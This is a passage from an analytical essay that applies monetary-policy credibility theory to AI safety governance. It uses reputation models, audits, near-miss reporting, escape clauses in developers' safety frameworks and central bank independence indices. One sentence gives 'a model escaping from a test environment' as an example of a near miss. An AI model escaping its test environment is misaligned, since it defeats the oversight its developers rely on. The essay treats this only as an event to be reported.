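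In the worked example, breaking a believed promise of zero inflation gains the policymaker 1.33 now. It costs 2 one period later, when people expect 2% inflation and the loss is 6 instead of 4. Let the discount factor δ be the weight the policymaker gives to the next period relative to this one. It keeps the promise if

2δ ≥ 1.33, or δ ≥ 2/3.

If people never trusted it again, it would lose 2 in every later period, and the condition would be

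2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.33, or δ ≥ 0.4.

If a period lasts a year, a δ of 2/3 means discounting the future at 50% a year, and few governments are that impatient. But the risk of losing office has the same effect as impatience. A minister who discounts at 5% a year but has a 40% chance of being out of office next year has a δ of about 0.57. It would take two years of distrust, rather than one, to deter this minister.

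A policymaker who falls short of the threshold can still keep a less ambitious promise. With a δ of 0.5 and one period of distrust, a promise of zero inflation fails in the example but a promise of about 0.3% holds, because allowing a little inflation reduces the temptation to cheat much more than it reduces the value of being trusted. Under Barro and Gordon's own loss function, rather than the one used here, the loss from one period of distrust exactly equals the gain from cheating before discounting, so any discounting rules out zero inflation.

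The argument also depends on an open-ended future. In a known final period, the policymaker has no reason to protect its reputation and will break its promise. People expect this, so keeping the promise in the period before would not win their trust, and the policymaker will break it then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A developer that believes its next model will settle the race between AI companies is in a similar position, because it expects no later launch at which lost trust would matter.

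Workers in these models are only trying to forecast inflation, not to punish the government. If everyone else expects 2%, then 2% is the right forecast. But many other patterns of expectation would also be self-fulfilling. People might trust the government again after one year or after ten, or might expect 1% inflation from the beginning. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, complains that the theory doesn't explain why the public would settle on a pattern that works well. He doubts that government announcements would help, because a government has obvious reasons to make false ones. The people judging an AI developer may be even harder to coordinate than a country's wage-setters, since a breach that makes a researcher resign may not bother a customer.

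### Policymakers of unknown type

In the models discussed so far, the public knows exactly what the policymaker wants. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) studies a public that has to work this out from what the government does. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) develops a similar model with two types of policymaker, one that has committed itself to zero inflation and one that cannot commit itself but looks the same from outside.

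Like the doves in Mihov and Sibert's model, the unbound type usually imitates the bound one at first. Once it inflates, everyone knows its type and expects high inflation for the rest of its term. As the end of the term approaches, a good reputation has less time left to be useful, so the unbound type becomes more likely to inflate, and in the last period it always does.

Let α be the probability that people give to the policymaker being bound, and p the chance that an unbound one would choose zero inflation anyway. After a period of zero inflation, α rises to

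α / (α + (1 − α)p).

Suppose α, the probability that the policymaker is bound to behave well, starts at 0.5. If an unbound policymaker would have behaved well only 20% of the time, one good period raises α to 0.83. If an unbound policymaker would have behaved well 90% of the time, α rises only to 0.53. So a strong incentive to imitate good behaviour improves behaviour in the short run, but makes good behaviour poor evidence about what the policymaker will do later.

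The public's doubts hurt even a policymaker who really is bound to deliver zero inflation, because output falls when inflation is lower than people expected. Backus and Driffill used this to explain why bringing inflation down can cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible. There is some evidence that reputation mattered in practice. King and Lu fitted a model of this kind to American data and found that policymakers able to commit prevailed after 1980, and that changes in reputation are central to understanding how inflation behaved.

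The predictions depend on what people believed at the outset, which the theory does not explain, and on what makes the tough type tough. Rogoff cites work by John Vickers in which the tough type dislikes inflation more, rather than being bound to keep it low. It can then prove itself by pushing prices down for a while, a sacrifice that an impostor would not make. Similarly, a cautious developer could try delaying a launch for longer than a careless one ever would. But outsiders would have to know that the model was ready and how much the developer lost by waiting, and they would learn both mostly from the developer.

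### When nobody can check the excuse

Everyone can see the inflation rate, but the reasons for it are harder to see. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) analyses a central bank that knows something the public does not. In the dispute it describes, the money supply grows faster than planned. The Federal Reserve explains that people want to hold more money and that it is only keeping prices stable. Its critics reply that it is inflating to create jobs. They cannot settle the argument, because only the Fed knows what demand for money it had forecast.

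The public could ignore all excuses and withdraw its trust whenever inflation passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5%, and chance events typically push inflation up or down by about 1 point (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1). A policymaker who aims for zero will exceed the threshold by chance about 7% of the time. One who cheats and aims for 1.33% will exceed it about 43% of the time. Cheating therefore raises the chance of punishment by about 37 percentage points, whereas previously it made punishment certain. One period of distrust means a loss of 2, so cheating now adds an expected loss of at most 0.73. That is less than the gain of 1.33, so even a perfectly patient policymaker would cheat.

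Longer punishments can restore the deterrent, but they also fall on policymakers who did nothing wrong. In Canzoneri's model, the central bank never cheats, but the economy still has periods of high expected inflation after unlucky forecasts. People know the bank is innocent, but they must withdraw their trust anyway, because the bank would start cheating if they didn't. Rogoff doubts that a real public would behave like this. People may be more inclined to forgive a bank they believe is honest, but then the threat of punishment would no longer deter cheating.

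*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) shows that when a central bank has private information about the economy, the best arrangement is a fixed cap on inflation, under fairly general conditions on how shocks are distributed. This is simpler than Canzoneri had expected. Below the cap, the bank can choose any inflation rate without giving reasons. The cap should be lower when the temptation to inflate is greater, and if the temptation is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

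The best arrangement in Athey and colleagues' model does not use reputation. If the bank chooses high inflation this year, the public does not expect more inflation next year as a result. A fine in an ordinary contract is income for someone else, but lost trust hurts society as well as the bank. Athey and colleagues show that this makes it better to limit what the bank can do than to punish it for doing too much. Their model assumes that the bank wants only what society wants. If the bank also cared about its own pay, a contract like Walsh's could in theory do better.

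A central bank can also choose how much the public knows. Rogoff discusses a model by Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer in which a bank deliberately controls the money supply imprecisely, so that people cannot tell how much it currently cares about jobs. The bank can then make inflation higher than people expect when it cares most about jobs, and lower than they expect when it cares less. An AI developer that would rather not reveal its risks can more simply avoid measuring them.

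*What Kind of Transparency?* concludes that a central bank should be open about how its policy affects the economy, but that openness about its own objectives is not necessarily desirable. For an AI developer, publishing its test results would be the nearest equivalent to openness about policy effects, and publishing a statement of its values would be the nearest equivalent to openness about objectives.

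### What ten clean launches prove

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can reasonably follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, provided they can judge its track record. A central bank adds to its track record every month, but a safety authority, or a developer that makes its own launch decisions, might go years without adding anything informative.

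Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 200 chance of a visible disaster at each launch, and a careful one has a 1 in 2,000 chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The careful developer is then about 1.0045 times as likely as the careless one to complete a launch without a disaster (0.9995/0.995). If outsiders start with even odds, then after ten launches without a disaster they should put the odds at about 51 to 49 that the developer is careful. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 660 such launches, or 66 years at ten launches a year. Even a careful developer would have a 28% chance of a disaster over that many launches.

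This calculation overstates how much a clean track record shows, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from one launch to the next. Each new model can do things its predecessors could not, so a clean record with older models is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

Such weak evidence does little to deter a developer from breaking its promise. In the launch game, a trusted developer gains 3 by breaking its promise and gets 2 from each launch where it keeps it. Suppose the only penalty for a breach is that outsiders never trust the developer again, so its promises earn it nothing at later launches. If outsiders see every breach, the developer keeps its promise when its discount factor from one launch to the next is at least 0.6. If they see only disasters and stop trusting the developer after one, the discount factor must be at least 0.9975. With a launch every three months,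 the developer would have to discount the future by no more than about 1% a year, before allowing for any chance that the company fails or its executives leave.

Long delays make this worse. Suppose the public in the inflation example discovered cheating only after five periods, and the policymaker gained 1.33 in each. A permanent loss of trust would then deter cheating only if δ were at least 0.83, compared with 0.4 when the public finds out at once. If poor security lets a thief copy a model's weights, the developer may not find out for years, and investigators may be unable to trace a later attack to the theft. The executives who approved the launch could have left long before then.

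Some harms would also be too large for any later punishment to match. If a careless launch has a 1 in 200 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, a tenth of the harm. After a catastrophe on that scale, ruining the company's reputation would not help the victims, and there might be no comparable launch for it to influence.

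A safety authority that blocks launches has a different difficulty, because the harm it prevents never appears. Suppose it blocks 20 models, one of which would have caused a disaster. Outsiders see 20 delays and no disasters, just as they would if all 20 models had been harmless. When a central bank is too strict, inflation eventually falls below its target, and the public can see that as easily as inflation above it. The public has no comparable sign that a safety authority is overcautious. If a competitor releases a similar model without incident, that is some evidence against the authority's decision, but a single launch is weak evidence here too.

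Reputation is therefore a poorer substitute for delegation in AI safety than in monetary policy. But the same calculation applies to the authority itself. Outsiders cannot learn much from outcomes about whether it is any good, which limits what delegation can achieve.

### Evidence other than disasters

Reputation can still work if outsiders judge companies on something they see more often than disasters. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he originally hoped companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. People must be able to check whether a company has met its standard, but they don't have to wait for a disaster. This pressure seems to have worked best for jailbreak resistance, which outsiders can test themselves.

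The results for security were more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to hire and build more for security, but staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller but useful improvements. He does not attribute the more mixed results to what outsiders could see, and there may be other reasons for them.

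The table extends the launch game to other kinds of evidence. Outsiders permanently withdraw their trust after one bad sign, and the probabilities are again illustrative.

| What outsiders see | Chance of a bad sign if the developer breaks its promise | Chance if it keeps its promise | Lowest discount factor that sustains the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Audits that catch half of all breaches | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
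| Near misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.95 |
| Disasters only | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9975 |

Procedural audits come closest to restoring the original mechanism. Before a launch, an auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and switched on the safeguards, so punishment depends on the breach itself and follows quickly. An audit can also enforce something like the inflation cap. Nobody can observe whether the risk of a launch is above 1 in 2,000, but an auditor can confirm that the developer limited the number of users until certain tests were complete, whatever it privately thought of the danger.

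Audits make a developer's promise to follow a procedure enforceable, but they cannot establish that the procedure works. A developer could pass every audit while running tests that detect nothing. Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may meet its letter and ignore its spirit, and an auditor with a checklist would reward them for it. Auditors who judge whether the safeguards are adequate would catch more, but their verdicts would be open to dispute, and they could punish a careful developer by mistake.

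Near misses are events that could have become disasters, such as a model escaping from a test environment without doing lasting damage. With the rates in the table, ten launches without a near miss would move even odds to about 72 to 28, and reaching 20 to 1 would take 32 launches instead of about 660. This improvement depends on honest reporting. If the careless developer reported only one in ten of its near misses, its reported rate would be 1 in 100, the same as the careful developer's, and the record would not help distinguish the two.

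Withdrawing trust after every reported near miss would encourage developers to hide them, just as cutting a safety head's pay for each recorded incident would encourage the head to hide incidents. It would be better to forgive near misses that a developer reports promptly and punish those it hides. Outsiders then need a way to find the hidden ones, such as protected reports from staff or logs that the developer cannot alter. An incident with an outside victim, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, is harder to conceal than one that stays inside the company.

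Leading indicators are measurements that ought to predict harm, such as how long testers need to get around a safeguard or how much internal use goes unmonitored. Every launch produces them, and outsiders can sometimes repeat them. But their value depends on whether they do predict harm. Suppose good readings are expected in 80% of a careful developer's launches and 50% of a careless one's. If outsiders were sure of these rates, seven good readings in a row would raise the odds that a developer is careful from even to more than 20 to 1. If they thought there was a 50% chance that a careless developer would also get good readings in 80% of launches, no number of good readings would raise those odds above 2 to 1.

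To remove that doubt, researchers would have to compare the indicator with actual harm, or at least with near misses, rather than just take more readings. For the worst dangers, they have few cases of either. Anthropic's large trial on biological risk still left the company in Karnofsky's grey zone, which suggests that money alone will not solve this problem quickly. Leading indicators therefore restore frequent feedback only about dangers that people already know how to measure.

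Forecasts that someone scores later help most with Canzoneri's problem of excuses that no one can verify. If the Federal Reserve had deposited its forecast of money demand with an outsider before acting, its critics could later have checked whether it had expected what it claimed. A developer could do the same with its forecasts of how long safeguards will last.

One wrong forecast proves little, but a run of errors in the developer's favour is suspicious. Suppose that for each safeguard, a developer estimates the number of days by which outsiders will have a 50% chance of having broken it. Honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and the ones that are too high favour launching. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 honest estimates would be too high is about 1 in 5,000.

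Scoring is much less useful for forecasts of disaster. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, a developer that claims it is 1 in 200 raises its expected squared error by only 0.00002, and outsiders would again need hundreds of launches to notice. Outsiders can use forecasts of common events to judge whether a developer is honest and well informed about those events, but they have to guess how far this carries over to rare ones. At four launches a year, with one forecast for each, the developer would need five years to make even 20 forecasts of common events. Making several per launch would be faster, but they might all be wrong for the same reason.

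## Escape clauses and emergency overrides

A strict promise of zero inflation rules out any response to a war or a banking collapse, and a hawkish central banker responds less than society would like. A government can write an escape clause that lets it depart from a rule in stated circumstances. It can also keep an override, the power to set aside one of the central bank's decisions without abolishing the bank. But if either is too easy to use, the government will also use it in ordinary years, and people will expect this when they negotiate wages.

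### The price of leaving a rule

Robert Flood and Peter Isard, in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), studied a government that follows a simple rule in normal times and uses discretion after large shocks. Each time it leaves the rule, it incurs a fixed penalty, such as a hostile debate in parliament or lost votes.

Suppose the rule in the one-period model is zero inflation. Once the shock has arrived, leaving the rule reduces the government's loss by

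λ²(k + πᵉ − ε)² / (2(1 + λ)),

so the government leaves if this is more than c. With λ at 0.5, k at 4, no shock and a public that expects zero inflation, the gain is 1.33, the same temptation as before. A shock that would cut output by 12% raises the gain to 21.3.

The table assumes that nothing unusual happens in 90% of years. In another 5% a shock would lower output by 12%, and in the remaining 5% a shock would raise it by 12%.

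| Cost c | When the government leaves the rule | Expected inflation | Expected loss, including c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | 2 | 9.40 |
| 2, if people expect the rule to hold in normal years | After large shocks | 0.14 | 6.74 |
| 2, if people expect the government to leave every year | Every year | 2 | 10.40 |
| 4 | After large shocks | 0.14 | 6.94 |
| 25 | Never | 0 | 7.60 |

A penalty (c) of 1 is too low to deter the government from overriding the rule in an ordinary year. The government ends up with the full inflation bias and incurs the penalty as well, which is worse than having no rule at all (a loss of 8.40). With a penalty of 25, the government never overrides the rule, even in a disaster. With a penalty between these values, it keeps inflation low in most years and still responds to a disaster.

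When c is 2, the result depends on what people expect. If they expect the rule to hold in normal years, the government would gain only 1.43 by leaving it in such a year, so it stays. If they expect 2% inflation, sticking to zero would cause a recession. The government would then gain 3 by leaving, so it leaves and proves them right. Any c above 3 prevents this. Maurice Obstfeld warned of the same problem in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991), which is about governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue at a cost. If people expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages and interest rates. Unemployment rises, and defending the exchange rate becomes so painful that the government devalues.

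In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that appoints a hawkish central banker and can override the banker's decision by accepting a penalty, c. The banker sets inflation first, knowing what would provoke an override. After a shock of −12, a banker who cared only about inflation would prefer zero, while the government would want about 5.4%. If c is 4, the government will tolerate anything within 2.3 points of its own choice, so the banker sets inflation at 3.1%, just high enough to avoid an override. Lohmann found that the best c is above zero but low enough that the threat of an override still influences the banker after extreme shocks.

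In her model, the government never uses its override, but having it still changes policy. Similarly, a safety authority that has never been overruled might be independent, or it might be approving launches it would have blocked if its decisions were final.

In Lohmann's model, the government shares society's aims, so a large gain from overriding means that society needs a different policy. A developer's gain also includes revenue. Suppose an override costs the developer 4 and an ordinary launch is worth 3. The authority can block that launch without being overridden. If the next model is worth 30 to the company, the authority has to give way, even though there is no emergency outside the company. An override should therefore cost a developer more when the launch is more profitable, for example by making it forfeit revenue from the model until an outside review is complete.

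It should also be easy for the board to block a launch that the authority approved, and hard to force through one that the authority refused. If the board blocks a model that turns out to be harmless, the company can launch it a month later, but if it forces through a model that turns out to be dangerous, the company may be unable to undo the damage.

### Suspending gold and the Bank Charter Act

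Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed weight of gold. Britain suspended this promise in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed it in 1821 at the old rate. The United States suspended it during the Civil War and resumed it in 1879. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause. People could see for themselves that there was a major war and expected the government to return to the old rate afterwards, so a suspension did not destroy their trust.

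Maintaining that expectation could do economic harm. Britain suspended the gold standard again in the First World War and returned to it at the old rate in 1925, although British prices had risen too much for that rate to suit the economy. Years of high unemployment followed, and Britain left the gold standard for good in 1931.

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, banks and merchants scrambled for notes, and the Bank came close to its limit. The Act contained no emergency provision. Each time, the prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank, allowing it to exceed the limit and promising to ask Parliament to protect it from the legal consequences. They also insisted on a high interest rate, at least 8% in 1847 and 10% in the later panics, which gave borrowers a reason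 to repay quickly. The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857, because in 1847 and 1866 the news that it could do so was enough to calm the panic.

Expecting an escape calmed these panics, whereas Obstfeld feared it would be destabilizing. Merchants hoarded notes because they thought the Bank might run out, and the letter removed their reason for hoarding. People who expect a devaluation, however, have a reason to sell the currency, which makes the devaluation more likely. AI developers are more like the currency holders, because a company that expects a rival to loosen its safeguards will prepare to loosen its own, and the rival may notice and loosen its safeguards in response.

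### Overrides in New Zealand, Britain and Australia

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 let the government replace the goal of price stability with another one, by a published order that lasted up to 12 months unless the government renewed it. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, issue an order giving the Bank instructions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used either power.

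Australia has had an override in its Reserve Bank Act since 1959. Morris (2025) sets out the procedure in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*. The treasurer and the Reserve Bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the Bank gives the treasurer a written statement of its position, and the treasurer can recommend a policy to the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice. The government must formally accept responsibility for the policy. The treasurer must then put the order, the government's explanation and the Bank's statement before both houses of Parliament. The Act sets no end date for the order.

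The override procedure is deliberately difficult for a government to use. A 1996 agreement between the treasurer and the Bank's governor called it "politically demanding" and argued that this strengthened the Bank's independence. No Australian government has used it, but the Bank has given way when threatened with it. In 1982, John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the Bank to release some of the money that commercial banks had to deposit with it, on condition that they lent it to home buyers. The outgoing governor warned that a formal request would start a "civil war". The new governor suggested alternatives, Howard raised the possibility of an override, and the Bank agreed to his request. Paul Keating, later treasurer and then prime minister, says that threatening an override worked for him too. He wanted higher interest rates to control inflation, so politicians do not always use the threat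 to get looser monetary policy.

In 2023, an official review recommended abolishing the override, because the convention against using it might not last and a future government could threaten the Bank with it. The Labor government introduced a bill to do so. The opposition backed the idea at first but withdrew its support as the 2025 election approached. The Greens had opposed abolition from the start, and the override remained in place.

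Morris welcomes this outcome. Interest rate decisions trade some people's jobs against stable prices, and she thinks elected politicians should have the last word on such trade-offs. She also argues that the threat of an override leads both sides to talk and reduces the risk of group-think. But when a threat succeeds, the government gets what it wants without the published statements that the Act requires, so it avoids most of c, the penalty for an override. A safety authority could discourage threats by publishing every request from executives to reconsider a decision.

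People can trust an escape more easily if they can verify what triggered it, know who decided on it, hear about it promptly and know when it will end. Wars and bank panics were triggers that everyone could see. The modern overrides have vague triggers or none, but they specify who decides and require publicity, and those in Britain and New Zealand also expire.

### Clauses in safety frameworks

METR proposed an escape clause for safety frameworks in 2023, in a passage that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces. The clause would apply if a developer believed rivals were creating unacceptably high risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer could keep building more powerful models, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work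 was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a narrow clause that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version broadened this clause. The company could now invoke it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in ordinary competition.

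Since the 2026 rewrite, the condition has worked the other way round. Anthropic promises less and will do more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
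- All competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These promises depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic may not know. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to find out how well competitors protect their models. He sees this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, not a solution to the race between companies.

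Version 3.4 also covers a decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry. If Anthropic justifies this partly by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how this affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

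OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is much less specific. It warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

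The table gives the wording of each provision a score of 2 for a clear requirement, 1 for a partial one, and 0 for a missing one. Other readers might score some provisions differently.

| Provision | Trigger others can verify | Named decision-maker | Publicity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's override (1989) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Britain's override (1998) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Australia's override (1959) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
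| METR's proposal (2023) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI (2025) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's rule on rivals' risks (version 3.4) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI has the clearest publicity requirement. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits the spiral that Obstfeld's argument suggests. If two developers both followed this rule, they could not keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other, because the rule would not let the less protective one loosen further. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to loosen their safeguards almost to its own level.

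Anthropic gets 1 for publicity because it can redact its reports and regular reports come out only every three to six months. It gets 1 for return because it must justify continuing again in each new report. Its named decision-makers are the strongest part of the arrangement, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who prepare the decision, will probably also judge whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role". Rewriting the clause may also be easier than using it, because the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust and could therefore remove the trust's veto without its consent.

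None of the developers' clauses has a fixed end date. A clause could let a developer use weaker safeguards for 90 days, after which the old ones would return unless the decision-makers renewed the exception and published their reasons. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can restore safeguards or withdraw access, but not for one whose weights have been published or stolen.

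### Would anyone be alarmed?

METR's proposal relied on openness to discourage developers from invoking the clause. Karnofsky considered keeping Anthropic's old policy until the company had to invoke its escape clause, but decided against it. He thought having one plan on paper and another in practice would confuse staff. He also expected that, in a political environment like that of February 2026, invoking the clause would not lead to "anyone being concerned or doing anything", and that other developers would learn they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He expected this because of the grey zone, in which a company cannot convince others that its models are dangerous.

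Williams and Freund partly agree. They think a pause would have been a credible warning because it is expensive, and that it could have led governments to act. In their view, a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment would not have the same effect. They also point out that a company with an escape clause has a reason to argue that it contributes little to the risk.

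The nearest thing to a test came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was not using an escape clause, since its new policy does not require a pause at this threshold. But Karnofsky had written that crossing a very similar line under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown.

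It is also a trigger that outsiders struggle to verify. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the policy describes. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Since even reviewers with confidential data could not be sure, the public had little chance of judging for itself. Anthropic had also redacted some of its forecasts for future models, which mattered more once its finding depended on expectations.

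The disclosure slightly supports Karnofsky's view that companies will be more honest about danger if admitting it does not force them to stop. But a company selling shares has a legal duty to tell investors about important risks, so the new policy may not be the reason for the disclosure.

Many people were alarmed about Anthropic that month. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The statement does not mention the prospectus, so it does not show that the disclosure caused the alarm. Investors seem to have been less worried. The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

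On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws that would limit the speed of AI development.

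Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it would delay its next model by six weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Karnofsky had predicted in February that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", but the political environment had changed since then, after the Hugging Face incident and a series of public warnings. One day's share price is also weak evidence, and investors may have decided that six weeks would not matter much. Still, the delay suggests that a company can slow down for safety without investors immediately punishing it.

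Karnofsky's prediction about escape clauses is untested, because Anthropic slowed down instead of admitting that its models were dangerous and continuing anyway. He may well be right that such an admission would achieve little by itself, so an escape clause should have consequences that do not depend on public alarm. Britain's override lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, whether or not voters are paying attention. A developer's exception could similarly lapse unless a body with no stake in the launch agreed to extend it.

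## Measuring independence, and what it predicts about inflation

The override powers in British, New Zealand and Australian law are public. To test whether independence lowers inflation, economists began with laws like these, scoring each country's central bank law and comparing the scores with inflation. Because some governments ignore their own laws, economists also looked for ways to measure independence in practice.

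### Scoring the law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They rated 16 features from 0 to 1 (most independent) and combined the ratings using weights they considered plausible. The table applies their method to West Germany, which had the highest score in the 1980s.

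| Group | Weight | What earns the highest scores | West Germany's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | A term of over eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government job | 0.69 | 0.138 |
| Policy-making | 0.15 | The bank sets policy, has the final word in a conflict and takes part in the government's budget | 0.67 | 0.100 |
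| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only goal, and the bank prevails if other goals conflict with it | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | A ban or strict limits on lending to the government and buying its debt | 0.61 | 0.307 |

The governor's score is the average of four ratings. West Germany got 1 for the governor's long term, 0.75 because the government did not control the appointment alone, 1 because the law had no provision for dismissal, and 0 because the law did not bar the governor from holding another government post. In the policy-making group, the rating for who has the final word in a conflict counts for half, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.67. The groups' contributions add up to just under 0.695, which Cukierman and colleagues report as 0.69. In the same decade, Switzerland scored 0.64, the United States 0.48, Britain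 0.27, New Zealand 0.24 and Japan 0.18.

Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives item in this score captures how conservative a bank's mandate is, in Rogoff's sense. This is different from independence. A bank whose law tells it to pursue full employment as well as stable prices gets only 0.4 on this item, even if nobody can interfere with its decisions.

The coding also involves judgement. The United States got 0 for dismissal, as if the president could remove the head of the Federal Reserve at will. Kohn (2026), a former vice chairman of the Fed, notes that the law allows the removal of governors only "for cause", generally taken to mean serious misconduct. The coders may have been scoring the chairmanship, a separate four-year position that the law does not protect in the same words. If they had given the United States 0.83, the score for countries that allow dismissal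 only on grounds unrelated to policy, its total would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.48.

Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published a simpler index in 1991, covering 18 rich countries. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) lists its 15 criteria. On most of them, a bank gets either one point or none. Eight concern political independence, such as whether the governor's term is longer than five years and whether the bank can set policy without the government's approval. The other seven concern economic independence, such as whether the government can borrow from the bank automatically. A bank gets two points if it has no responsibility for supervising commercial banks, so the maximum score is 16.

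The two indices have only nine features in common. Gabriel Mangano compared them in 1998 and found that the two teams disagreed about nearly 60% of countries on whether the central bank could legally buy new government debt, even though this was a factual question about the same laws.

Newer datasets track changes in the laws over time. Romelli's dataset covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, using 42 criteria in six equally weighted groups. Two groups are new. One covers the bank's finances, including who approves its budget and who gets its profits, and the other covers its published reports. Romelli counts 370 reforms that changed a country's score, 279 of which raised it. The average score rose from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.67 in 2018–2023.

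*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) applies the criteria of Cukierman and colleagues to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga finds 426 reforms, of which 345 raised a country's score and 74 lowered it. Her scores correlate at 0.91 with the original scores and at 0.75 with Romelli's. The countries that earlier datasets left out tend to be more authoritarian and to have less independent central banks, so those datasets probably overstated average independence worldwide.

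A few decisions can also account for much of a change in average independence. In Romelli's data, central banks in low-income countries are now almost as independent as those in high-income countries. Much of this is due to a single reform in 2010, which raised the score of the central bank shared by several West African states from 0.36 to 0.81. Garriga finds that since 2000, reforms have strengthened objectives, policy-making powers and limits on lending, but have not increased the average protection of governors.

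### Measuring independence in practice

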